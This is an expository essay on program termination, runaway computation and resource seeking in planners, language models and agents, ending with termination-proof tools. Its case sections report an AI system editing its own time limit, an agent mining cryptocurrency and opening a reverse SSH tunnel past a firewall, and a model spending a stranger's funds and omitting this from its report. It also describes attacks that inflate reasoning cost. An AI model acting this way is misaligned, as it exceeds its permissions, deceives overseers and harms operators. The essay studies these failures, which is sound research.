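Qualitative numeric planning instead describes the numbers less precisely. In *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, Bonet and Geffner (2019) study problems in which an action can raise or lower a variable only by an unknown amount. The plan can test whether a variable is zero but can't read its value. It therefore can't count, which is why these problems are decidable.

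One of their examples has two variables, X and Y, which both start above zero. The goal is X = 0. The plan has two rules:

- If X > 0 and Y > 0, do action b, which lowers Y.
- If X > 0 and Y = 0, do action a, which lowers X and raises Y.

Suppose X starts at 2, Y starts at 1, and each reduction is by 1. The plan does b once, which lowers Y to 0. It then does a, which lowers X to 1 but might raise Y to 1,000. In that case, the plan has to do b 1,000 more times before it can do a again. The second time it does a, X falls to 0 and the plan ends. Every run ends, but we can't calculate a maximum number of steps in advance, because a can raise Y by any finite amount.

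This requires reductions to have a minimum size. If a variable could keep halving, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on, it would never reach zero. Bonet and Geffner therefore consider runs in which every change is at least some positive amount ε, unless it takes the variable to zero. The plan must work for every positive ε.

Srivastava, Zilberstein, Immerman and Geffner published a termination test for such plans in 2011. It works on a diagram of the plan, with one point for each combination of answers to the tests and an arrow for each possible move between them:

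1. Look for a group of points that the plan can go round in a cycle.
2. Within the group, find a variable that some action lowers and no action raises.
3. Delete the arrows that lower this variable, because the plan can follow them only finitely often without leaving the group.
4. Repeat. If no cycles remain, the plan always ends. If a cycle remains and no variable qualifies, the plan can run forever.

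In the example, action a lowers X and nothing raises it, so the test first deletes the arrow for a between the two points where X > 0. The only remaining cycle repeats b, which lowers Y. Nothing in this cycle raises Y, so the test deletes that arrow too, and no cycles remain.

Suppose we change action b so that it also raises X. Now each variable goes up in one action and down in the other, so the test can't delete anything. The plan can in fact run forever. From X = 1 and Y = 1, b may lead to X = 2 and Y = 0, and a may then lead back to X = 1 and Y = 1.

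A plan can stop without reaching the goal, so the planner must also check that the goal stays reachable from every point the plan can get to. A planner can generate plans and test them one by one, but the number of plans grows extremely fast with the number of yes-or-no tests they use. Five tests have 32 combinations of answers, and with two possible actions for each combination there are more than four billion plans. With ten tests, the number of plans has 309 digits. Bonet and Geffner avoid this search by translating the problem into another type of planning problem, whose solutions don't need a separate termination test.

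### When another calculation is worth its cost

The planners described so far use more memory because their programs store more states. They don't weigh the benefit of further computing against the resources it would use. A planner that does can stop before its search is complete, but in some cases the result leads it to continue indefinitely.

Suppose the goal is worth 1, and the chance that the plan contains an error after k checks is 1/2^k. The first check reduces that chance from 1 to 1/2, and the tenth reduces it from 1/512 to 1/1,024. Every check helps, so if there is no penalty for checking, another check is always worth making.

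A small penalty for each check makes the planner stop. If the penalty is 0.001 of the goal's value, the ninth check is worth making because it reduces the chance of error by about 0.002. The tenth would reduce it by slightly less than 0.001, so the planner stops after nine. If the penalty is a thousand times smaller, the planner stops after 19, and if it is a million times smaller, after 29. Even a tiny penalty keeps the number of checks low, because each check reduces the chance of error by half as much as the one before.

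Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this way of thinking in work published around 1990. They treated each computation as an action with its own value:

net value = expected value of the action chosen after computing − expected value of the best action now − cost of computing

A computation is useful only if it might change what the system does. Suppose a route planner estimates 30 minutes for one road and 40 for another. If more computing could change each estimate by at most four minutes, the planner would still choose the first road, so the extra computing isn't useful, even though it would make the estimates more accurate.

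A planner can use the same rule to decide when to give up a search that might never end. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a plan exists, and if it does, each hour of search has a 10% chance of finding it. Each hour uses resources worth 1% of the goal's value. Every unsuccessful hour lowers the probability that a plan exists, and after 21 hours it is below 10%. The next hour then has less than a 1% chance of success, so it is no longer worth the resources. The planner stops, although it hasn't proved that no plan exists and might have found one in the next hour.

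This method's weakness is its estimates. If the planner overestimates the chance of success, or doesn't lower it after each failure, it will search too long. Estimating the value of a computation also takes computing time, so practical systems need quick approximations. Russell and Wefald's simplest method considers one step at a time, which can make a system stop too early when two more steps would help together but neither would help alone.

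If checking carries no penalty, a planner that makes every worthwhile check before it acts will never act, which is worse than stopping after one check. But some systems can act first and check afterwards. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them quickly, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. If the goal doesn't penalize further counting, the AI has a reason to keep checking and to build better equipment to check with.

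### Using an allotment and seeking a larger one

A chess program may use all the time on its clock, but it has no way to obtain more than the rules allow. A planner can use up its allotted resources simply because its search hasn't finished or because it calculates that continuing is better than stopping. To seek more resources, it also needs actions that can obtain them and a model that connects them to its goal.

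Suppose our planner is allotted nine checks, and one possible action is to rent a server for ten more. Renting would reduce the chance of error by almost 0.002, from 1/512 to less than 1/500,000. It is worth including in the plan if it costs 0.001 of the goal's value, but not if it costs 0.01.

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that this reasoning applies very generally. Computing and physical action need energy, matter, space and time, so more of these would help with almost any goal. Bostrom similarly called resource acquisition a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that systems with quite different final goals would have a reason to pursue it. A system could have this reason without valuing resources for their own sake or containing a programming error.

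The incentive to demand more resources is strongest for open-ended goals. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a second factory may be worth as much as the first. If the goal is a single correct plan, the benefit of more resources soon becomes small. After nine checks, all further checks combined can add at most 1/512 of the goal's value, so no amount of extra computing power is worth more than that to the planner.

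A planner may never stop, even though computing always costs money, because its calculation includes only the costs that its goal takes into account. If the goal counts only correct plans, the owner's bill for electricity and the server gives the planner no reason to stop checking, however large the bill is. Including the bill in the goal would help, provided that the designers give it enough weight compared with the value of success.

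Acquiring resources can also be risky. If renting the server brings a 1% chance that someone notices and shuts the planner down, the expected loss is about 0.01 of the goal's value, five times the possible gain. This is a good reason to expect restraint from a system with a modest goal and attentive operators, but a weaker one if the goal is open-ended or the system can avoid being stopped. Bostrom is mainly concerned with systems capable enough to avoid being stopped.

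Another suggestion is that the planner accept any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 95% chance of success. Five checks would be enough, since they reduce the chance of error to about 3%. Bostrom replies that the goal doesn't rule out extravagant plans that also pass this test. The planner could indeed choose such a plan, but the risk also depends on how it searches. A breadth-first planner finds the shortest acceptable plan first, and renting a server usually makes a plan longer.

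Even if few AI systems calculate the value of resources in this way, others could start acquiring resources without doing so. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a learning system happens to do something that gives it access to more computing power. If this improves its score, the feedback makes the behaviour more likely in future. Nobody has to program a desire for computing power, and the system doesn't have to work out why the behaviour helps.

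It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a planner rented more machines deliberately or a cloud service added them automatically. Many cloud services add machines when a program needs more memory, so a breadth-first planner could go from one machine to a thousand even if it had no action for renting a server and no information about the machines it runs on. Its memory use over time might look exactly like that of a planner that rented the machines deliberately. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to find out who or what requested the machines, and whether the planner would have requested them if the service hadn't added them automatically.

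## Runaway computation observed in language models and agents

Language models and agents have kept running long after anyone wanted them to stop. Sometimes the rule that should have ended the run failed. Sometimes the system kept searching for an answer that didn't exist, as a planner can when its problem has no solution. In a few cases the system took an action that could give it more time, money or computing power than its operators had allotted. The remedy depends on the cause, because a token limit will end a repetitive answer but won't restrain a system that can edit the limit.

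### How a language model stops

A language model's vocabulary includes a stop token. When the decoding rule picks it, the program running the model ends the answer. Otherwise the answer goes on until it reaches an outside limit, such as a maximum number of tokens, or until somebody halts the program.

Suppose the decoding rule picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, and the stop token has a probability of at least p at every step, whatever the text so far. The chance of getting through n tokens without stopping is then at most

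(1 − p)^n.

If a language model has a constant 0.001 probability of ending its answer at each token, the chance that it is still generating is 37% after 1,000 tokens, 0.7% after 5,000 and 0.0045% after 10,000. This chance approaches zero, so the answer ends with probability 1, but it has no guaranteed maximum length.

The minimum has to be the same at every step. If the stop token's probability were 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, it would always be above zero, but the chance of never stopping would be

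3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) that the stop token's probability has a fixed minimum whenever the numbers in the network's last layer are bounded in size, which holds for most common designs. But that minimum may be too small to keep answers short. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a stop token that scores 20 below all the others has a probability of about 4 × 10^−14. If the probability stayed at that level, the average answer would be about 24 trillion tokens long.

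### Greedy decoding and endless text

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. If the stop token had a probability of 0.3 at every step and some other token always had 0.4, greedy decoding would never stop, while random sampling would stop within 20 tokens more than 99.9% of the time.

Welleck and colleagues proved that a language model can generate text endlessly under any decoding rule that ignores the lowest-ranked tokens, as most common rules do. They constructed a small network that always ranks the stop token last, so these rules never select it and the text never ends, even though the network's own probabilities give endless text a probability of zero.

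They also found the problem in trained models. With greedy decoding, one type of recurrent network failed to end its text within 1,500 tokens on 12% of openings, a limit more than ten times the length of any training text. When the same networks sampled from the whole vocabulary, every text ended within the limit. GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, failed to end its text within 500 tokens on 38% of openings with greedy decoding.

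A model that has generated 500 tokens might still stop at the next one. But if it has a fixed context window and greedy decoding fills that window with copies of one phrase, the same window contents will soon recur. The model will then repeat the phrase forever, as any deterministic machine that receives no new input repeats itself once it returns to an earlier state.

Welleck and colleagues modified GPT-2 so that the stop token becomes more probable at each step. The combined probability of all other tokens shrinks by at least 0.25% per token. After about 277 tokens, the stop token therefore has more than half the probability, and greedy decoding must pick it. No text reached 500 tokens. The model's predictions got worse, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rising from 20.9 to 27.3. Greedy decoding also could no longer produce a text much longer than 277 tokens, even when the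 task needed one.

### Reasoning models that repeat themselves

Looping became rarer as models grew and their training data improved, but came back with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times.

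All nine models looped at low temperature, where decoding nearly always picks the most probable token. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in only 4%. The smaller model looped on 51% of hard problems and 13% of easy ones.

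Pipis and colleagues explain part of this with a simple calculation. Suppose the training examples take a useful next step 80% of the time and restate an earlier fact 20% of the time. If the small model can't tell which of ten possible steps is the useful one, it does best in training by giving each of them a probability of 8% and the restatement 20%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable option, so the model restates the fact. It faces the same choice at the next step and restates the fact again.

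One of their examples fits this account. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on a problem about pairs of letters, repeating that each word is a sorted pair. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the same text up to just before the loop, it made progress. The problem could be solved from there, so the fault was in what the small model had learned.

In another example, the model made progress but then made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake. More randomness removed most loops, but the small models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher, because randomness lets a model leave a loop without teaching it the useful step.

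In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B on 22%. With reasoning on, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%. Neither looped on any problem from AIME 2025, so the rates depend heavily on the task. Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may loop less.

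Duan and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and looping across all their models. In the DeepSeek–Qwen family, the looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, which agrees with the results of Pipis and colleagues. But three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters had rates between 27% and 31%.

Their measurements also help explain why models rarely get out of a loop. In the cases they examined, the model restated the same ideas in different words before it began to repeat whole sentences, often after phrases beginning with "But" or "Wait". Once the exact repetition began, the model's next token became almost certain, which left the stop token with almost no probability. The model therefore fails to stop on its own, and in practice a token limit has to end the answer.

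### Questions that have no answer

A model can also reason for too long without repeating itself word for word. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, took 582 school mathematics questions and removed a number that each one needed. A runner does some sprints three times a week, for example, but the question no longer gives the length of a sprint. The right response is to point out the gap. The table gives the average length of the answers and how often the models did so:

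| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, number missing | Pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning) | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when the question had no answer, and two of the three pointed out the problem less often than the models that didn't reason. OpenAI's o1 pointed it out more often than any other model in the table, so reasoning at length doesn't necessarily have this effect. In the simplest test, "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes and then answered 2.

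These searches have no answer, but they differ from the planning problems for which no algorithm can tell whether a plan exists, because it is easy to see that a sprint of unknown length gives no total. Fan and colleagues found that the reasoning text often mentioned the missing information early on, but the models continued anyway and guessed at what the user had meant. The stopping rule also failed, since the models kept going after they had produced what they needed for a correct reply. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and another language model graded the answers.

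### Inputs that prolong reasoning

Attackers can exploit this tendency with inputs designed to make a model reason for as long as possible. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports tests of such inputs on ten models, three of them commercial. The most effective set produced answers averaging 18,759 tokens, compared with 1,158 for a collection of short factual questions and 4,268 for a harder collection. The inputs also produced 1.56 times as many reasoning tokens as AIME problems did.

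*OverThink* (2025) describes an attack on reasoning models and agents designed only to increase the cost of each answer. Defences that check for harmful output may therefore miss it. The paper also cites another group's attack, which produced up to nine times as many reasoning steps but requires access to the model's internal calculations.

Computation that eventually stops can still be expensive. The attacker sends a short message, and the operator pays for the long reply. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,158 tokens cost about $11,600, while a million answers of 18,759 tokens cost about $188,000. A token limit caps the loss on each answer but not the number of messages.

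Security organisations treat this as a weakness of the application around the model. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in the list of ten major risks published by the non-profit security group OWASP, covers applications that let users run a model excessively and without control. The consequences it lists are denial of service, financial loss, slower service and theft of the model. Theft is possible because someone who can collect unlimited answers can train a copy on them. "Unbounded" here means that the application sets no effective limit, whether or not the computation would have ended by itself.

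OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of LLM security risks in August. Unbounded consumption is now sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by a security company, adds that the entry rose from tenth place and now focuses on the gap between the attacker's cost and the operator's, and on the resources that reasoning models use. An agent that takes resources without permission may fit better under "excessive agency", which is third.

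### Agents that repeat their actions

Agents can get stuck repeating whole actions as well as phrases. *DeLoop* (2026) measured the effect of this on a set of tasks called CodeGym, using agents whose older text was compressed into summaries. It counted an action as looping if the action repeated earlier work and returned nothing new. With the model Qwen3-8B, runs that contained a loop had 6.5 looping actions on average. They took 10.5 more actions and used 11,000 more tokens than other runs.

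Runs with loops also failed more often. Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of runs with loops and 68% of runs without them, while Google's more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% and 12%, respectively. Loops take up actions that the agent could have used for the task, but they may not explain the whole difference, since a hard task could cause both the looping and the failure.

Instructing a model to finish is sometimes enough to end a loop. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for analysing DNA data whose open model tended to repeat a tool call instead of finishing. When the program around the model detected the repetition, it instructed the model to write its summary. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases over six sessions. In the other two, the agent reached a fixed limit on the number of calls.

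Many agents lack such a limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that searches an agent's code for loops that could keep calling a model or tools with no effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 public projects and confirmed 68 faults in 47 of them (0.7%). Other methods found seven faults that the program had missed, so the true number is somewhat higher.

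One fault was in a virtual assistant from NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty answer, the program added the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and called the model again. The program had no limit on the number of attempts, so it would have run forever if the model kept returning empty answers.

In another project, the loop continued for as long as the model requested web searches, and each request made the conversation longer. The model rereads the whole conversation on each call. If a conversation starts with 1,000 tokens and grows by 100 per call, the model reads 595,000 tokens in the first hundred calls and about 51 million in the first thousand, which is about 86 times as many tokens for ten times as many calls.

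Popular toolkits for building agents offer limits on the number of turns, but developers leave them out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place. For example, a limit of ten turns per attempt doesn't bound the total if the surrounding program can start any number of attempts. All 68 faults are failed stopping rules in code, and Hou and colleagues don't claim that each of these agents has actually run away.

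### The AI Scientist and its time limit

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist to propose ideas in machine learning, write and run experiments, and turn the results into papers. The developers' paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024), reports three incidents in which the system used or sought too many resources.

In one run, the system wrote an experiment that relaunched itself. Because the experiment had no condition for stopping the relaunches, the number of running processes grew out of control until a person intervened.

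In another run, the system changed an experiment to save a copy of the network after every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte. Saving a 40-megabyte network 25,000 times would use about that much space. This was wasteful, but the storage could grow only while training continued, and the system didn't need to seek extra space to fill the disk.

The third incident comes closest to seeking resources. When experiments exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. More time would have helped it finish, which fits the general argument about resource acquisition. Another, more ordinary explanation is that programmers often fix timeout errors by raising the timeout, and language models learn from their code. The paper describes these as attempts and doesn't present them as evidence of a general drive to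 gain resources.

The developers link all three incidents to the system's minimal sandboxing, which left little separation between its code and the rest of the computer. A later paper about the system, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), repeats the accounts of the time-limit and storage incidents and still describes the sandboxing as minimal.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that the system also failed to carry out five of twelve ideas because of coding errors and often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. These loops were short because the program allowed at most five rounds of changes.

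### Cryptocurrency mining by ROME

Researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba developed ROME, an agent for programming and similar work. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training strengthens whatever scores well. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes models trained this way as exceptionally prone to breaking constraints their developers took for granted. These anecdotes can't show how often this happens.

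*Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' paper about ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a series of alarms about machines used to train ROME. The machines had tried to reach the internal network, and some of their traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money by performing large numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker.

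The alarms recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared their times with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. They saw in the logs that ROME had started the actions itself. It had used graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside the network that lets an outside computer bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. ROME was not prompted to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it.

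Press accounts differ from the paper on whether the behaviour occurred during training. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* states that it "wasn't seen in the training stage". According to the paper, it happened during training, but the firewall revealed it before the team's measurements of training progress did. Live Science does explain that ROME did not consciously decide to mine and that the behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning.

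The developers' phrase "instrumental side effects" suggests that mining served some further goal, but they give no evidence that it improved ROME's score. Money would help with a programming task only if the agent could spend it on something useful. ROME might instead have reproduced commands from its training data. They also don't say how much currency the mining produced or who controlled the outside computer. Their account is good evidence that an agent used computing power without authorisation, but much weaker evidence that it sought resources as part of a plan.

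A token limit would have been the wrong safeguard here, since the mining program could run without the model writing any more text. The firewall detected the activity, but its alarms didn't prevent later episodes. The developers responded by creating training examples in which the agent faces a security risk and completes the task safely.

### Later cases in 2026

A case from October 2026 differs from ROME's mining because the model took resources to meet a need that its task had created. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reports that an OpenAI model had no funds for a coding task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. The financial loss was probably small, since developers use test currency to try out software and it normally has no market value.

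An AI agent can also mine cryptocurrency because its makers built it to. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that attackers built to take over poorly protected AI models, steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Its traffic might look much like ROME's to a firewall, although ROME had no instructions to mine.

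## How termination is proved, and how far the proofs reach

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, but tools can prove that many programs do. A termination tool gives one of three answers: "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". It is sound if its definite answers are always right. A tool that always outputs "unknown" is sound but useless, so developers compete on how rarely their tools give that answer.

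Any sound tool that always gives one of the three answers can be improved. We can write a program that runs the tool on the program's own text and does the opposite of any definite answer, as in the halting proof, but stops if the answer is "unknown". A sound tool can only output "unknown" here, so we know the program stops, and we can add it to the tool as a special case. The improved tool can then be improved again in the same way.

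Most termination tools must give an answer that holds for every input. This is harder than the halting problem for a single input, where running the program can at least confirm that it stops.

### Ranking functions

Here is a short loop on whole numbers, in which y never changes:

while x > 0:
 x = x − y

With x = 10 and y = 3, x goes through 7, 4 and 1 to −2, and the loop ends after four passes. To cover all starting values at once, we need a ranking function, a quantity that falls at every pass and cannot fall forever. If y is at least 1, x itself is a ranking function. It falls by at least 1 at every pass, and the loop continues only while x is above zero, so the number of passes can't exceed the starting value of x.

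The loop runs forever if y is 0, because x stays at 10, or if y is −1, because x climbs to 11, 12, 13 and so on. The proof therefore applies only when y is at least 1.

The ranking function also proves termination only for exact whole numbers. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, if x starts at 2^60 and y is 1, the computer rounds x − 1 back to 2^60, so the loop never ends.

Some loops need more than one ranking function. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, add the line y = y + 1 to the end of the loop above. Starting from x = 1 and y = −2, the values of x and y are then:

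(1, −2), (3, −1), (4, 0), (4, 1), (3, 2), (1, 3), (−2, 4)

At first x rises, so x alone is not a ranking function. No other linear formula ax + by + c works either. Each pass lowers the formula's value by ay − b, and if a isn't 0, this amount is negative for some values of y, so the value rises. If a is 0, the formula is by + c, which either never falls or falls without limit as y grows. But the run has two phases. While y is 0 or less, −y falls from 2 to 1 to 0. Once y is positive, x falls until the loop ends. The pair (−y, x) is a multiphase ranking function, which proves that the loop ends from every start.

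Every deterministic program that always terminates has a ranking function, namely the number of passes that remain. This doesn't help anyone find a useful one. The Collatz rule makes a very short program:

while n ≠ 1:
 if n is even, n = n/2; otherwise n = 3n + 1

From n = 27, the number climbs as high as 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 passes. If the program stops for every positive whole number, the number of passes remaining is a ranking function, but proving that this number is always finite is the original problem. By 2020, David Barina had checked by computer that the program stops for every start below 2^68, about 3 × 10^20 numbers, but infinitely many starts remain unproved.

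### Splitting a program into cases

A real program can follow many paths through its loops, and it may be hard to find a single formula whose value decreases on every path. Tools therefore often prove termination for one group of paths at a time.

Suppose a plan with loops has two actions: a, which lowers X and may raise Y, and b, which lowers Y. The termination test first rules out runs that do a infinitely often, then runs that eventually do only b. If X and Y are whole numbers, the pair (X, Y) is a lexicographic ranking function, like the hours and minutes on a countdown timer, where the minutes can jump back up to 59 whenever the hours fall.

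UAutomizer, a tool developed at the University of Freiburg, automates this method. It picks one path that goes round a loop forever, finds a ranking function that rules the path out, and works out which other paths the same function rules out. It removes all these paths and picks another from those that remain. If none remain, the program terminates. If it can find neither a ranking function for a path nor a proof that the path runs forever, it returns "unknown".

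The cases have to cover whole runs of any length, because lowering some quantity on each pass doesn't guarantee termination. For example, when action b also raises X, every action still lowers X or Y, but the plan can run forever.

### Proving that a loop never ends

Failing to find a ranking function doesn't show that a loop runs forever, since the tool may not have looked hard enough. The usual proof of non-termination is a recurring set, also called a recurrent set. This is a set of states with three properties:

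1. The program can reach some state in the set.
2. In every state in the set, the loop continues.
3. From every state in the set, the next pass can lead to a state in the set.

For the loop that subtracts y from x, the states with x > 0 and y = 0 form such a set, because a pass changes nothing. The states with x > 0 and y ≤ 0 also form one, because a pass leaves y unchanged and never decreases x, so the next state is still in the set. This larger set covers runs in which x keeps growing and no state repeats.

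Checking a limited number of steps usually proves neither termination nor non-termination. If x starts at 1,000,001, the loop is still running after a million passes whether y is 1 or 0. It ends on the next pass if y is 1 but never ends if y is 0.

There are two exceptions. If the check covers every possible input and all of them finish within the limit, it proves termination. If the program takes no new input and the check finds an exact repeat of the program's full state, it proves non-termination. PROTON, which won the termination category of the leading competition in 2025 and 2026, uses a bounded checker to look for recurring loop states, according to *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026). If it finds none, it falls back on what the paper describes as "high-confidence termination checks" from another tool.

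### Language models as termination tools

That competition is SV-COMP, the International Competition on Software Verification. In 2025 it compared 62 verification tools on 33,353 tasks in C, as Beyer and Strejček (2025) report in *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*. Termination was one of six properties it tested.

Sultan and colleagues tested language models on that year's termination tasks, a set of 2,328 C programs averaging about 6,000 tokens. Of these programs, 65.6% terminate on every input. A model could answer that a program always terminates, that it can run forever, or "unknown". A model that answered that a program can run forever also had to provide a witness, a graph of program states and steps that contains a cycle. UAutomizer then checked whether the program could follow the graph forever.

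The competition's scoring punishes wrong answers much more than it rewards right ones:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | +2 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, valid witness | +1 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Does not terminate", wrong | −16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | −32 |

Under these rules, answering "terminates" gains points on average only if the answer is more than 94% likely to be right. Always answering "terminates" would lose an average of nearly ten points per program, even though it would be right about two-thirds of the time.

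The models gave 20 answers to each program. For the consensus score, Sultan and colleagues drew ten of these at random and used the verdict only if all the definite answers among them agreed. Otherwise the answer counted as "unknown". They also calculated F1 scores, which combine two measures for each class of program: how many of the model's verdicts were right, and how many of the programs in that class it found. An F1 score of 1 is perfect. The F1 scores below are for single answers:

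| Model or tool | Score, one answer | Score, ten-vote consensus | F1, terminating | F1, non-terminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| PROTON | 3,685 | – | – | – |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | – | – | – |
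| AProVE | 2,219 | – | – | – |

The maximum score was 4,079. With consensus voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third behind PROTON. CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model (*CWM*, 2025), came just behind UAutomizer. Meta trained it partly on records of how variables in Python programs change line by line.

Voting raised the scores because it replaced many wrong answers with "unknown", but it lowered most F1 scores, which count "unknown" as a mistake. With voting, GPT-5's F1 scores were 0.98 and 0.96, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell to 0.94 and 0.89. GPT-5's ten answers per program failed to agree on 3% of programs, Claude's on 8% and CWM's on 22%.

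The models' witnesses were much worse than their verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program can run forever, its witness was valid only 41.4% of the time, compared with 40.7% for Claude. GPT-5's graphs always had the right format, but UAutomizer could not confirm an endless run from more than half of them. The real competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers confirms it, so an official entry might have done somewhat better.

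A correct answer of "terminates" scores two points even without a proof, so the high scores show that the models predict termination well. These predictions are useful to a programmer looking for likely faults, but they don't guarantee termination as a ranking function does, and a user who sees only the verdict can't tell whether it is right.

The format of the witness may be part of the difficulty. Sultan and colleagues also asked for a formula that describes exactly which inputs make a program run forever. For the loop that subtracts y from x, the right formula is "x > 0 and y ≤ 0". They would mark "x > 0 and y = 0" as wrong, because it misses some endless runs. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87% of the formulas and 80% of the graphs right at the first attempt. On 40 programs with products and squares, it got 77% of the formulas right.

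GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads running at once, where it failed on 15%. It made almost no errors on simple loops and recursion. All the models did worse on longer programs. The test programs are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because the models could also write formulas in a format that isn't available online, but this evidence is indirect.

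OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these results probably understate what current ones can do. The specialised tools have also continued to develop. SV-COMP (2026) lists 2,146 termination tasks with a maximum score of 3,734. PROTON won again with 3,368, followed by UAutomizer with 2,616 and AProVE with 2,077. PROTON got 90% of the maximum in both years, but the tasks changed, so the scores are not directly comparable. Sultan and colleagues finished their work after the 2026 entry deadline and suggest that language models could enter in 2027.

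### Proofs that a network proposes and a solver checks

Finding a ranking function is hard, but checking one is usually much easier. A neural network can therefore propose a function and a separate program can check it. If the function fails the check, the tool tries again or outputs "unknown" rather than a false proof.

Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, used networks so small that one can write them out. One of their examples is:

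while x < y or x < z:
 x = x + 1

Their method runs the program on random inputs and records the variables at each pass. It then trains a network f so that its output falls by at least 1 between each recorded state and the next. The penalty for a pair of states is

max(f(after) − f(before) + 1, 0).

A fall from 5 to 4 has no penalty, staying at 5 has a penalty of 1, and a rise from 5 to 7 has a penalty of 3. The design of the network prevents its output from going below zero. For this loop, two neurons are enough:

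f = max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0)

If x = 5, y = −3 and z = 10, the output falls from 5 to 0 in steps of 1. The recorded runs can't prove that the output always falls, so a solver searches all whole numbers x, y and z for a pass in which it doesn't, and proves that there is none. The loop continues only if x is less than y or z, so at least one of the output's two terms is positive and falls by 1, and neither rises.

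With seven neurons, the method proved termination for an average of 97.2 of 124 programs over five runs. AProVE proved 102, an earlier version of UAutomizer 96 and DynamiTe 84. Giacobbe and colleagues had written 14 of the programs themselves to show the tools' strengths and weaknesses, and their method did especially well on these. On the other 110, it averaged 84.2, behind AProVE's 98 and UAutomizer's 95.

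Its failures fall into three groups. Sometimes the runs contain too little information. For example, the loop that replaces x with −2x + 10 while x > 0 makes more than one pass only if x starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so random inputs rarely show how it behaves. Sometimes the network is too simple to represent the ranking function, for instance when the function depends on whether a number is even. Sometimes the guess is right but the solver can't prove it without an additional fact, such as that two variables are always equal.

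A solver can also help the network improve. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) trains a network on sampled runs of a system, then uses a solver to check the function the network computes over all states. If the check fails, the solver returns a state where the function breaks the rule, and training continues with that state included.

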